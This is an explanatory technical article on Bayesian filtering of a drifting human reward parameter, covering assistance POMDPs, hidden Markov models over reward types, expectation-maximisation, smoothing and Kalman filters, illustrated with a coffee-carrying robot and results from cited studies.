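# Bayesian filtering of a drifting human reward parameter

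## What is being tracked, and why does ordinary reward learning fail when it moves?

Bayesian filtering of a drifting reward parameter lets an assistant, such as a household robot, a recommender system or a chatbot, keep a current estimate of what a person wants as those wants change. The assistant cannot observe the wants directly, so it computes a probability for each possibility from the person's choices, corrections and answers to questions, all of which are weak and sometimes misleading evidence. Engineers use the same mathematics to track aircraft from noisy radar echoes. Because an aircraft moves between echoes, the tracker has to account for movement as well as error. Most research on learning what people want accounts for error in the evidence but not for changes in the wants.

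### A cup of coffee and a laptop

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) uses a robot arm carrying coffee as its running example. A person pushes the arm when it tilts the cup or holds it too high, and the robot treats the push as information about the task. *Optimal Transport for Correctional Learning* (2023) has a similar arm that should avoid a laptop on the table. An arm carrying coffee across a table where someone is working might have a choice between a direct path over the laptop and a slower detour around it. The person wants the detour on most days, but on the morning of a deadline they may prefer the direct path because it gets them the coffee sooner.

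Both works describe the person's wishes with a reward function, a rule that gives a score to each way of doing the task. The score is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of the path:

R(path; θ) = θ₁ × (clearance from the laptop) + θ₂ × (speed)

The weights θ = (θ₁, θ₂) are the reward parameter. They fix what the person currently wants. (Losey and colleagues also subtract a penalty for the person's effort, so that the robot gains nothing by waiting for a push.)

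The rest of the discussion uses an example with invented numbers. Both features range from 0 to 1. The detour has clearance 0.8 and speed 0.3, and the direct path has clearance 0.3 and speed 0.8. The person is one of two reward types. Type A is careful, with θ = (3.2, 1.0), and scores the detour 2.86 and the direct path 1.76. Type B is in a hurry, with θ = (1.0, 3.2), and scores the detour 1.76 and the direct path 2.86. Drift is any change in θ over time, here a change from one type to the other.

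Drift is a change in the weights θ, rather than in the situation. If somebody takes the laptop away, the robot should go straight across, but only the features have changed, not the weights. The distinction is less clear in an example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), in which a person does not want breakfast because they have just eaten it. If the designer makes hunger a feature, nothing has drifted, but if the designer leaves it out, θ changes several times a day. Carroll and colleagues do not say which is right and let the answer depend on what the learning method can distinguish. Drift therefore depends partly on the choice of features, because whatever the designer leaves out may appear as changes in the weights.

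### From wishes to choices

To learn θ from behaviour, the assistant needs a choice model: the assumed probability of each human choice, given θ. The usual one is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an option rises exponentially with its score:

P(option i | θ) = exp(R(i; θ)) / Σⱼ exp(R(j; θ))

The sum runs over all the options j on offer. With only two options this reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula,

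P(detour over direct | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(detour; θ) − R(direct; θ))))

For type A the scores differ by 1.1, so the formula gives a 0.75 probability of choosing the detour; for type B the difference is −1.1 and the probability is 0.25. A careful person therefore still picks the direct path one time in four, through inattention or for reasons the features don't capture. A type A person is three times as likely as a type B person to choose the detour, so observing one detour is 3 to 1 evidence for type A.

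Doubling both weights would raise the probability from 0.75 to 0.90. The size of θ therefore reflects both how much the person cares and how consistently they choose. Under this model, someone who only becomes more careless looks the same as someone who cares less.

*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), a robotics paper, models reward as a weighted sum of features and human choices with a softmax (Boltzmann) rule. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) describes the linear form as standard in theoretical work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique by which developers tune language models on people's comparisons of answers. Carroll and colleagues call the Boltzmann model "clearly wrong" as a description of people. It does not separate the effects of temptation, tiredness and false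 beliefs from preferences. This matters more when θ can move. For a learner that assumes θ is fixed, occasional lapses may average out, but a tracker may mistake an hour of tiredness for a temporary change in preferences.

### Assistance as a decision problem with a hidden part

The standard mathematical frame is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of the next state, and a reward for each step. In a POMDP, the decision-maker cannot see part of the state, so it acts on a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden part. For the coffee robot, the visible part is the position of the arm and the hidden part is θ. The person's pushes and choices are the observations, and the choice model gives the probability of each.

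In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) model assistance in this form and call the model a hidden-goal Markov decision process. Their assistant sees what a person does but not the person's goal, such as the dish a cook has in mind or the folder a computer user is looking for. A new goal is drawn at the start of each episode and "remains constant throughout an episode". Losey and colleagues also make θ part of the state and specify that it stays constant. Their process covers a single task, so this is consistent with their earlier remark that people's objectives can change from one day to the next.

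Later work mostly kept the convention. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), by Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, an assistant helps a player build a house in Minecraft, and θ is the complete plan of the house, one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. Real players needed significantly fewer actions with its help. Laidlaw and colleagues use the term "assistance POMDP" for the problem of choosing the assistant's policy when the human's is given. They draw θ once, together with the starting state, and their transition rule changes only the game world, so θ stays fixed. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) also draws the state and goal jointly at the start, and the robot then updates its belief after each human action.

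Nothing in the POMDP frame demands a fixed θ. The hidden part of a state may have a transition rule like any other part:

fixed: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ

moving: θₜ₊₁ drawn from P(θₜ₊₁ | θₜ)

The drift prior is the assistant's version of that second line, its assumption about how, how often and how far θ changes. *BECON* (2026) treats drifting preference weights and a changing budget as hidden parts of the state. It proves that an optimal assistant still needs only its current belief, because once that belief and the next action are given, the earlier history adds nothing to the forecast of future states, observations or rewards. The proof applies to the exact belief, computed with the true transition rule, so it doesn't cover an assistant with a mistaken drift prior.

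Even with the right rule, choosing the best help is hard. Fern and colleagues proved that the hidden-goal problem is PSPACE-complete (a class believed to be harder than NP-complete) even when the goal is fixed and the world is deterministic. Losey and colleagues get around this by planning as though θ will become fully visible at the next step. This splits the problem into estimating θ from the evidence and planning well for the current estimate. The drawback is that a robot that plans this way never acts just to find out what the person wants. However, the split lets researchers study estimation, which is the filter's task, separately from planning.

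*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) uses no drift prior. It lets the preference change arbitrarily in every round, provided the sequence is fixed before play begins. The paper gives learning rules for the human and the assistant whose average reward eventually reaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. Two features of the set-up make this possible. The human also learns and can signal the current preference each round, so the assistant has to learn the signalling code rather than the path of θ. The assistant also sees the reward after every round. The coffee robot has neither advantage, because it must infer θ from behaviour that was not intended as a signal, and it does not observe the reward.

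*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) argues that existing assistance games cannot represent the "open-ended, evolving preferences" of people who talk to language models. This seems right for open-ended preferences, because a belief assigns probabilities to a specified set of possibilities, and a person can express a wish outside that set. Evolving preferences are less of an obstacle, since modeling them requires only a transition rule for θ.

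### What dynamic-reward processes add

Carroll and colleagues go a step further with the dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), which has a single transition rule for the world and the person together, P(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ). Here s is the state of the world, θ is the person's reward parameter, and a is the assistant's action. Because the rule includes a, the assistant's actions can change what the person wants.

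The formalism also has a separate reward function for every value of θ, and any of them can score any step. With a fixed θ the question of whose standard to apply never comes up. With a moving one, an assistant could try to maximise

real-time reward: R(step 0; θ₀) + R(step 1; θ₁) + R(step 2; θ₂) + …

or

initial reward: R(step 0; θ₀) + R(step 1; θ₀) + R(step 2; θ₀) + …

and the two can recommend opposite actions. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who for the sake of her health tells her assistant to refuse all future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to forget that and order fast food. A good filter will report that Alice now wants fast food. It cannot settle whether the assistant should order it. Could one simply write θ into the state and be done? Carroll and colleagues argue not: doing so either adopts the real-time objective without defending it or leaves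 the objective unspecified.

So filtering answers the narrower question of what θₜ is now. DR-MDPs take the reward functions as given, but Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in practice someone has to learn them, which a filter could help do. An assistant that acts only on the filter's estimate serves the person's present self. Hardly anyone would object to this in the example of coffee over a laptop, but in Alice's case someone might, possibly Alice herself.

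### Predict, then update

Every Bayes filter repeats two steps. Write bₜ(θ) for the belief after t pieces of evidence. The predict step moves the belief forward in time, before any new evidence arrives, by asking where θ could have gone:

predicted b(θ′) = Σ P(θ′ | θ) bₜ(θ), summed over all θ

The update step multiplies the result by the choice model and rescales it so that the probabilities add up to one:

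bₜ₊₁(θ′) = P(new choice | θ′) × predicted b(θ′) / (the same product summed over all θ′)

When θ is a continuous set of weights, integrals replace the sums.

Suppose the robot gives type A a probability of 0.90, and under the drift prior the person keeps the same type for one more step with probability κ = 0.95. The predict step gives 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86. The robot has observed nothing new, but it is a little less sure because the person has had time to change. The person then picks the direct path. The odds for type A, 0.86 to 0.14, shrink by a factor of three, and its probability falls to about 0.67.

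When κ is 1, the predict step leaves the belief unchanged, and the update step alone is ordinary reward learning. Losey and colleagues write their belief update this way, and so does *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), in which a robot asks a person to choose among trajectories and combines a prior over the reward parameter with the probability of each answer. Fixed-θ learning is therefore also a Bayes filter, with a drift prior that assigns zero probability to any change.

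With that prior and no predict step, the belief is the starting belief multiplied by one factor per choice. The order of the factors doesn't affect the product, so shuffling a year of choices would leave the final belief unchanged, and a detour from last winter counts as much as one from this morning.

### Twenty choices one way

The coffee robot starts at even odds between the types and assumes θ is fixed as it learns. The person then chooses the detour 20 times in a row. Each choice multiplies the odds for type A by three, so they reach 3²⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1.

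Then the person's circumstances change and they become type B. Each choice of the direct path divides the odds for type A by three. After ten such choices the odds are still 59,049 to 1, after 19 they are 3 to 1, and they don't reach even until the twentieth. Until then, a robot that plans for its average estimate keeps going around the laptop, because the detour has the higher expected score whenever type A is more likely.

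The wait is 20 cups only if the person picks the direct path every time. A type B person does so only three times in four, and each detour cancels one direct choice, so the net progress averages half a choice per cup and the expected wait is 40 cups. The wait grows in proportion to the lead that the old evidence has built up, so a robot that has served someone longer takes longer to detect that they have changed. After 100 uninterrupted detours, the expected wait would be 200 cups.

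A predict step removes most of this inertia. Applying κ = 0.95 once to the belief of 3.5 billion to 1 cuts the odds to 19 to 1, because a 5 per cent chance of a switch limits confidence in what comes next to 95 per cent. Less contrary evidence is then needed to overturn the belief.

The fixed-θ learner can also settle on weights the user never holds. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) considers users who switch between two sets of weights, and points out that methods fitting a single reward function treat the switching as noise. If the coffee drinker holds each set half the time, they choose the two paths equally often, and the best single fit puts equal weight on clearance and speed. That fit describes someone indifferent between the paths, although the coffee drinker had a definite preference every morning.

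How much damage the assumption does depends on the kind of evidence. In the learning rule that Losey and colleagues derive, each push shifts the weights in proportion to the difference between the path the person wanted and the path the robot had planned. Old pushes count as much as new ones in this rule too, but the person stops pushing once the robot has the path right. The sum then stops growing, so evidence of a changed preference doesn't have to outweigh a long record of agreement. The calculation with the 20 choices applies where evidence keeps coming after the assistant has learned the preference, as when a robot watches someone choose the same path every day.

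Fern and colleagues limit the damage in another way, by starting over with each task. Their assistant gathers evidence about the person's goal during an episode, then discards it and keeps only a general estimate of which goals are common. This works well if people change their minds exactly when tasks end. If they change mid-task, evidence about the old goal misleads the assistant, and if they don't change at all, the assistant has discarded useful evidence.

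### Gradual drift, jumps and returns

A drift prior has to say something about the manner of the change, and preferences move in different ways.

In gradual drift, θ changes in many small steps, as when the coffee drinker grows a little more relaxed about the laptop each week. Carroll and colleagues build a faster version into a cooking game, based on the idea that doing a task makes a person enjoy it more. Each onion a player delivers moves the weight on delivering onions halfway from its current value to its maximum, so it rises from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. A Kalman filter suits gradual drift in the weights because it assumes small random steps. A forgetting factor, which shrinks the influence of old evidence at a steady rate, has a similar effect without a model of the steps.

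A jump is one large step, as when Alice drops her diet or the coffee drinker replaces the laptop with one that can survive a spill. Evidence from before the jump may be misleading. Changepoint detection suits this case because it estimates how long ago the last jump happened and relies on the evidence since then.

Sometimes a person returns to an earlier preference. For example, they might hurry on weekday mornings and take care the rest of the time. Bıyık's users switch like this between two sets of weights, and the rule for switching must also be learned. A hidden Markov model over a short list of reward types suits this case because it keeps the old types and can return to one after a few of the person's choices, instead of learning it again.

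The evidence rarely shows which of these is happening. Suppose the person takes the direct path three mornings in a row after 20 detours. The cause could be a jump, a deadline that will pass by Friday, or chance. A type A person has only a 1 in 64 chance of taking the direct path on any given three choices, but over a hundred cups, at least one such run is more likely than not.

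## How does a filter follow a person who switches among a few reward types?

A hidden Markov model can estimate the probability that three mornings of the direct path reflect a change of type rather than chance. It assumes that the person has one of a few reward types at each step and occasionally switches between them. The model is "hidden" because the assistant never observes the type, and "Markov" because the chance of a switch depends only on the current type, not on how long the person has held it or what came before.

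The designer has to supply the list of types, a choice model for each one, and a transition matrix T. The entry Tᵢⱼ is the probability that a person of type i will be of type j one step later, so each row adds up to one. The simplest matrix for m types uses a single staying probability κ and treats all moves as equally likely:

Tᵢⱼ = κ if j = i, and (1 − κ)/(m − 1) otherwise

*Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (Huang, Mun and colleagues, 2025) uses this matrix for a robot that works out which part of an assembly job a person is reaching for. A designer who knows more about the person can make the entries unequal. *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries* (Basu, Bıyık and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a driver who may be defensive, neutral or aggressive. A defensive driver is more likely to become neutral than to turn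 aggressive at once, so the designer can give the direct switch from defensive to aggressive a probability of zero.

With the matrix in place, the predict and update steps fit into one line:

bₜ₊₁(j) = Lⱼ × Σᵢ Tᵢⱼ bₜ(i) / (the same product summed over all j)

Here Lⱼ is the probability of the new choice if the person is of type j. Statisticians call this the forward recursion. It uses only the previous belief and the new choice, so the assistant doesn't have to store earlier choices. With m types, each step takes about m² multiplications.

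### What the staying probability implies

A person who has just become type A remains type A for exactly d steps with probability κ^(d−1) × (1 − κ). The average stay is 1/(1 − κ) steps, which is 20 cups of coffee for κ = 0.95 and 1,000 cups for κ = 0.999. How long the stay lasts in time depends on the length of a step. Huang and colleagues set κ to 0.99 in a filter that updates 30 times a second, so the average stay is 100 updates, or about 3.3 seconds.

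A staying probability below 1 also stops the belief from reaching certainty. In the coffee example, each choice is 3 to 1 evidence between the two types. After a long series of detours, the filter assigns some probability q to the person not being type A. The predict step adds roughly 1 − κ to q, and the next detour divides the result by about three. The two effects balance when q is about (1 − κ)/2. The exact limit of the belief in type A is 0.974 for κ = 0.95 and 0.9995 for κ = 0.999. With κ = 0.95 and even odds at the start, five detours bring the belief to 0.971, and the next hundred add only 0.003.

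### Three contrary cups

Suppose the belief has levelled off and the person then starts taking the direct path every time. The table gives the probability of type A after each predict step and each update.

| Direct choices in a row | κ = 0.95, predicted | κ = 0.95, updated | κ = 0.999, predicted | κ = 0.999, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.974 | – | 0.9995 |
| 1 | 0.927 | 0.809 | 0.9985 | 0.9955 |
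| 2 | 0.778 | 0.539 | 0.9945 | 0.9838 |
| 3 | 0.535 | 0.277 | 0.9828 | 0.9501 |
| 4 | 0.299 | 0.125 | 0.9492 | 0.8616 |
| 5 | 0.162 | 0.061 | 0.8609 | 0.6735 |
| 6 | 0.105 | 0.037 | 0.6731 | 0.4070 |

With κ = 0.95 the belief falls below one half at the third direct choice, and with κ = 0.999 at the sixth. The robot needs only three more choices even though the assumed chance of a switch is 50 times smaller, because the evidence from successive contrary choices multiplies. Once the belief has levelled off, a longer earlier record no longer increases this delay, as it would for a fixed-θ learner.

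If the person goes back to being careful after hurrying for a long time, three detours in a row make type A the more likely type again.

After three direct choices, the filter with κ = 0.95 still gives type A a probability of 0.28, although an unchanged type A person makes such a run only 1 time in 64. A type B person makes it 27 times in 64, so the run is 27 to 1 evidence for type B, but the belief started at 38 to 1 for type A. Those figures alone would leave type A slightly ahead. The probability of type A falls to 0.28 because the filter also allows for a switch during the three cups.

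The filter will therefore sometimes give false alarms. A careful person who never changes will make three direct choices in a row about once every 84 cups on average, and six in a row about once every 5,460. Other patterns can also cause false alarms. With κ = 0.95, two direct choices, a detour and another direct choice bring the belief to 0.497, so the robot will misjudge an unchanged person somewhat more often than the runs of three alone suggest.

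### Learning the types and the transitions

So far the robot has been given both sets of weights and κ. In practice it usually has to learn them from past choices that aren't labelled with the person's type. The standard method is expectation-maximisation (EM), which starts from a guess at these values and alternates between two calculations.

The expectation step takes the current guess as true. For every step in the record it computes the probability that the person was of each type, and for every pair of neighbouring steps the probability that they moved from type i to type j. The maximisation step then treats these probabilities as fractional counts:

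new Tᵢⱼ = expected number of moves from i to j / expected number of steps that start in i

If the expectation step attributes 100 cups to type A, and 5 of the cups that follow them to type B, the new chance of leaving type A is 0.05. The maximisation step also refits each type's weights to all the choices, counting each choice in proportion to the probability that the type produced it. The two steps repeat with the new values until the values stop changing. Each round fits the record at least as well as the one before. The procedure can still get stuck on a poor answer that no small adjustment improves, so it is worth running from several starting guesses.

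*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) applies EM to animals moving through mazes. A single move in a maze earns little and makes sense only as part of a route. Refitting a reward type therefore requires inverse reinforcement learning, which means finding a reward function that explains a whole sequence of actions.

Zhu and colleagues used their switching model to test whether goals change in steps or smoothly. They compared it with a method that lets the weights on a few reward maps drift gradually. In a simulated 5-by-5 grid, an agent heads for the far corner and has a 30 per cent chance of switching between pressing on and going home each time it hits a barrier. The switching model predicted held-out moves better than the smooth one, which is expected because the simulated agent switches in steps. The one-reward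 version of the new method also beat the one-reward version of its rival, so some of the gap comes from how the two methods fit a reward rather than from switching. Zhu and colleagues report the same ranking for real mice in a maze with 127 nodes. This is better evidence for steps, because the researchers did not build step changes into the mouse data, although the difference in fitting may account for some of the gap there too.

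If the coffee drinker is each type half the time, only the order of the choices can distinguish them from someone indifferent. With κ = 0.95, two successive choices agree 61 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for an indifferent person. Choices ten cups apart still agree 54 per cent of the time. The size of the excess over 50 per cent depends on how distinct the types are, and the rate at which it fades as the choices get further apart depends on κ. These differences are too small for a few dozen cups to give a precise estimate of either κ or how distinct the types are.

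Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank*, show that more data doesn't remove the ambiguity. Even a learner that knows the exact probability of every action at every moment can explain those probabilities with infinitely many reward functions, and when rewards may change, the ambiguity recurs at each time step. They therefore choose the explanation with the fewest switches. Their algorithm starts at the end of the record, extends one constant reward backward for as long as it fits, and then begins a new interval. They prove that this gives the smallest possible number of switches, and the algorithm doesn't need to know in advance how many rewards there are. A high κ also favors few switches, but as a soft preference.

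Basu and colleagues asked people for a sequence of choices, because a single comparison between two driving clips cannot show whether an odd answer was a mistake or a change of mood. They showed people a short scene, asked them to choose between two ways it could continue, and then asked for another choice that carried on from the first. Their model has a separate set of weights for each mood on features such as speed and distance to other cars. Other weights determine how the last scene affects the next mood, so an aggressive merge by another car can make impatience more likely.

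The method recovered both sets of weights from simulated users who had two moods. With 10 real people, however, the two moods it learned for each person were nearly the same, with average rewards that differed by 6 to 12 per cent, and people's ratings of the resulting drives did not depend significantly on mood. People did rate drives from the learned weights above drives from altered weights, so the method had learned something about their taste in driving. Basu and colleagues suggest that legal driving leaves little room for two different moods and that a simulation may not make anyone angry. They also say that separating moods within such a narrow range would take more questions. We therefore cannot tell from this study whether these people had one reward type or two that the questions failed to separate.

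### Filtering and looking back

The expectation step uses smoothing, which draws on the whole record, including what the person did later. Smoothing combines the forward recursion with a second pass that runs backwards from the end, and it can give a very different answer from the filter.

In the example with κ = 0.95, the filter gave type A a probability of 0.28 after the third direct choice. If the person then takes five detours, smoothing raises the probability for that third cup to 0.82, because a lapse now looks more likely than a switch and a switch back. If the person instead makes five more direct choices, smoothing lowers it to 0.03. Smoothing can also date a switch earlier than the filter did. After the first direct choice, the filter still gave type A a probability of 0.81, but after two more direct choices, the smoothed probability for that first cup is 0.43.

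Smoothing is the right tool for learning κ and the weights because it uses the whole record. But a robot that has to carry the coffee now cannot use observations from the next five cups. A method that divides a finished recording into types therefore solves an easier problem than the robot's, and its accuracy is weak evidence of how quickly a filter would have detected each switch.

### When the true preference is not on the list

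The probabilities in a belief sum to one over the listed types, so if the person changes to a type that isn't on the list, the filter has to divide its belief among wrong types. Suppose the coffee drinker now gives equal weight to clearance and speed, and alternates between the two paths. With κ = 0.95, the probability of type A settles into a cycle between 0.64 after each detour and 0.36 after each direct choice. The robot keeps changing its plan even though the person's preference is constant. It also predicts worse than a coin toss, giving the person's actual choice a probability of about 0.44 each time instead of 0.50.

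An assistant can check its list of reward types and its transition matrix by keeping a running score of the probabilities it gave to the choices people made. A score that stays worse than chance is a sign that the list or the matrix is wrong. A designer can also add a catch-all type that gives every option the same probability, though this would only show that something is missing, not what the person wants.

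A longer list of reward types needs more data, and the extra types may not correspond to anything. Zhu and colleagues note that some methods that determine the number of types from the data create redundant types and switch rapidly among them. They prefer that a researcher set the number by hand. Setting the number by hand is not very satisfactory for an assistant that serves one person over years. Huang and colleagues name the fixed list as a limitation of their own system and would like future versions to add new intentions and remove old ones.

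### When switching depends on history

With a constant κ, someone who became type B a minute ago is as likely to leave it at the next step as someone who has been type B for a month. The most likely length of stay is a single step, whatever κ is, and with κ = 0.95 about half of all stays end within 14 steps. O'Reilly's *HMM with State Duration Modeling*, a textbook section, calls this a serious shortcoming that experimental evidence has exposed. A constant κ would suit the coffee drinker badly if they hurried for five weekdays and took care for two days at the weekend. A hidden semi-Markov model gives each type its own distribution of stay lengths, but the filter must then also track how long the current stay has lasted.

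Other switches depend on what has happened to the person. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaces the transition matrix with a small recurrent neural network, which takes the steps so far as input and outputs a probability for each type. EM fits the network and the rewards together. (The model's short name is PRISM, but it is unrelated to the PRISM dataset of conversations with chatbots.)

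Their first test is a 5-by-5 grid in which the agent grows frustrated. Each collision with a barrier raises a hidden counter, which returns to zero when the agent switches between pressing on and giving up. The chance of switching is 0.15 times the counter, up to a limit of 0.9. No constant κ can represent this, although a Markov model could if the designer included the counter in the hidden state.

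The recurrent model predicted the agent's held-out moves best, with the ordinary Markov version close behind. To assess the learned rewards, Sheng and colleagues measured how far the values computed from each one were from the true values. When the agent had given up, the error was 5.60 for the recurrent model, 6.12 for the Markov model and 6.74 for a model with a single reward. When the agent was pressing on, the single-reward model did best, with an error of 2.06 against 2.40 and 2.51 for the other two. Sheng and colleagues state that the recurrent model had the lowest error in both conditions, but their results table contradicts this for the second. The gain from modelling history was therefore modest, even though they had designed the environment to require it.

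They also used recordings of ten thirsty mice that explored the 127-node maze for seven hours, with water available at most once every 90 seconds. The model found three goals, which the researchers identify as seeking water, going home and exploring. Its log-likelihood on held-out data was −0.65, against −0.73 for an earlier history-dependent method. If these are averages per step, the model gave the mice's actual moves a typical probability of 52 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for the earlier method. The comparison may overstate the new model's advantage, because the network's input at each step includes the mouse's move at that step.

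The same method, applied to recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control, separated the task into phases of approaching an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling. A person can move between these phases without changing what they want, so the result shows that the method can find structure in behaviour but is weaker evidence that people's reward weights switch. All of this work used complete recordings. Sheng and colleagues mention a preliminary version with an explicit transition rule, which a filter would need. It predicted about as well but gave reward maps that were harder to interpret.

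### A filter working beside people

Huang and colleagues ran the forward recursion live. In their experiment, a person and a robot arm assembled four pairs of wire connectors. The person lined up the pairs in any order, and the robot pushed each pair together. If a push failed, the person could take hold of the arm and guide it.

The robot tracks intentions at two levels. The lower level is the place the person is reaching for, and the upper level is whether they are working independently or want to guide the robot's arm. Each upper intention has its own set of lower ones. The filter first scores the lower intentions by how well they explain the movement of the person's wrist, then averages those scores to score the upper intentions, and uses the result to reweight the lower ones. The predict and update steps are the same as in a filter that tracks weights on speed or safety instead of goals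 and ways of working.

Much of what keeps the system from reacting too quickly is outside the transition matrix, so κ = 0.99 alone gives the wrong idea of how fast the robot responds. An early version of the movement model allowed too little deviation from the predicted wrist motion, which made the belief overreact, and the researchers had to loosen it. The robot also waits until the probability of a location has stayed above 0.8 for two seconds before it adds that location to its job list.

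Ten people used four versions of the robot, about six times each. One version worked alongside the person and could not accept guidance, and another moved only when the person guided it. The other two tracked the person's intentions, and one of them kept checking, as it approached, whether the person really wanted to guide it.

| Version | Time (seconds) | Person's energy (joules) | Failed assemblies per trial | Trust (out of 5) |
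|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alongside only | 103 | – | 1.84 | 2.6 |
| Guided by hand only | 64 | 31.8 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Tracks intentions | 171 | 13.4 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Tracks and checks | 167 | 8.9 | 0 | 4.0 |

Tracking saved the person effort and avoided failed assemblies, but the job took more than twice as long as with hand guidance alone. People also felt somewhat less safe with the version that tracks and checks (3.7 out of 5) than with the hand-guided robot (4.3). One participant said this was because the robot was trying both to avoid them and to cooperate with them.

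The check seems to have helped when the robot misread someone. In trials with at least one misreading, the person's energy averaged 9.3 joules with the check and 20.5 without it. The time fell from 202 to 178 seconds with the check, but the standard errors are 29 and 39 seconds, so that difference could easily be chance. Huang and colleagues did not test other values of κ or a version that assumed the intention never changed, so their results support the system as a whole but don't show how much of the benefit came from its drift prior.

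## How does a Kalman filter follow weights that drift gradually?

A short list of reward types can't represent a coffee drinker who grows a little more relaxed about the laptop each week. The weight on clearance passes through many values as it falls from 3.2 to 1.0, and the assistant needs a belief that covers all of them. A Kalman filter represents this belief as a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). For a single weight, it needs to store only two numbers, an estimate m and a variance V, which measures how uncertain the estimate is.

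### One weight, one reading at a time

Suppose the coffee drinker sets a dial every morning to show how much clearance matters, and sets it honestly but inaccurately. The filter assumes that

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + wₜ, where wₜ has mean 0 and variance q

yₜ = θₜ + vₜ, where vₜ has mean 0 and variance r

The weight θ follows a random walk, moving each day by a small random amount w. The dial reading y is the weight plus an error v. The variance of w is q, called the process noise, and the variance of v is r, called the observation noise. With q = 0.01, the weight typically moves by 0.1 in a day and by 1 in a hundred days, because the variances of the daily steps add and the typical distance is the square root of their total.

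In the predict step the estimate stays where it is, because the random step is as likely to go up as down. The uncertainty grows:

P = V + q

The update step combines a prediction m of variance P with a reading y of variance r. Multiplying two bell curves gives another bell curve. Its precision (one divided by the variance) is the sum of the two precisions, and its centre is the average of m and y, weighted by precision. After some rearranging, this becomes

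K = P / (P + r)

new m = m + K × (y − m)

new V = (1 − K) × P

The difference y − m is the surprise, and the estimate moves by K times that surprise, where K is the gain. The gain is close to 1 when the prediction is uncertain and close to 0 when the dial is unreliable.

The table starts from an estimate of 2.0 with variance 1, and uses q = 0.01 and r = 1.

| Reading | Predicted variance P | Gain K | New estimate | New variance |
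|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.010 | 0.502 | 2.50 | 0.502 |
| 3.5 | 0.512 | 0.339 | 2.84 | 0.339 |
| 2.4 | 0.349 | 0.259 | 2.73 | 0.259 |
| 3.3 | 0.269 | 0.212 | 2.85 | 0.212 |

The new variance always equals K × r, so with r = 1 it equals the gain. The estimate moves halfway to the first reading, but only a fifth of the way to the fourth.

### Where the gain settles

The gain doesn't keep falling to zero. Each reading removes some uncertainty and each day adds q, and eventually the two balance. At that point the new variance plus q gives back the same P:

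P × r / (P + r) + q = P

Multiplying out gives P² − qP − qr = 0, so

P = (q + √(q² + 4qr)) / 2

For q = 0.01 and r = 1, P is about 0.105 and K is about 0.095. The variance after each update is then also about 0.095, which is the average squared tracking error if q and r are right. With q = 0, the filter is the fixed-θ learner again. It averages the starting guess and all the readings, and after 100 readings its gain is down to 0.01.

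The steady gain K depends only on the ratio of q to r, and when that ratio is small, K is roughly its square root. Cutting q a hundredfold, to 0.0001, therefore cuts K about tenfold.

With K = 0.095, the influence of a reading halves about every seven days. If the coffee drinker's reward weight drops overnight from 3.2 to 1.0, the estimate covers half the distance in seven readings and nine tenths of it in 23. The estimate also lags behind a steady trend. If the weight falls by 0.05 every day, the estimate ends up about 0.48 too high on average, which puts it nine and a half days out of date. This happens because the filter assumes a random walk, which has no preferred direction, so it always predicts no change. Aircraft trackers deal with this by estimating velocity as well as position. A learner of preferences could likewise estimate the trend, though it would need more evidence to do so.

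A similar lag appears in *PREFER* (2026), which tests assistants that summarise product reviews for a simulated user. The user's interest shifts steadily from one aspect of the product to another, then stops shifting. Both learners tested lagged behind the shift. The one that chose review passages partly at random recovered better, apparently because the other got stuck showing the old aspect.

The formulas for P and K don't use the surprises, so someone could compute every gain in the table before the first reading arrived. If the dial reads far below the estimate for three mornings in a row, the estimate falls, but its uncertainty doesn't rise in response. This suits gradual drift, where large surprises come from the dial's errors, but it is a poor response to a jump.

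### Several weights at once

With more than one weight, m becomes a list of estimates and V becomes a covariance matrix, with the variance of each weight on the diagonal and the links between weights elsewhere. The steps keep their form, as in the version that Duran-Martin (2025) gives in the thesis *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning*:

predict: m⁻ = F m, and P = F V Fᵀ + Q

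update: K = P Hᵀ (H P Hᵀ + R)⁻¹, new m = m⁻ + K (y − H m⁻), new V = (I − K H) P

Q and R are the matrix versions of q and r, and I is the identity matrix. F describes how the weights would move without noise, and for a random walk F equals I because they would stay where they are. H describes how the reading depends on the weights.

Suppose the coffee drinker reports how much better the detour is than the direct path. The two paths differ by 0.5 in clearance and by −0.5 in speed, so H = (0.5, −0.5). Assume the predicted weights are uncorrelated and each have variance 1, and the report has an error variance of 0.1. The update reduces the variance of the difference θ₁ − θ₂ from 2 to 0.33, but leaves the variance of the sum θ₁ + θ₂ at 2. The robot can now predict fairly well which path the person prefers, but the report gives it no information about whether both weights are large or both are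 small.

The covariance matrix records this as a positive link between the two weights, which affects later updates. If a direct report on clearance then comes in 1.0 higher than predicted, with the same error variance and no drift in between, the filter raises the clearance weight by 0.85 and the speed weight by 0.61. A point estimate doesn't store the link, so the same report would leave its speed weight unchanged.

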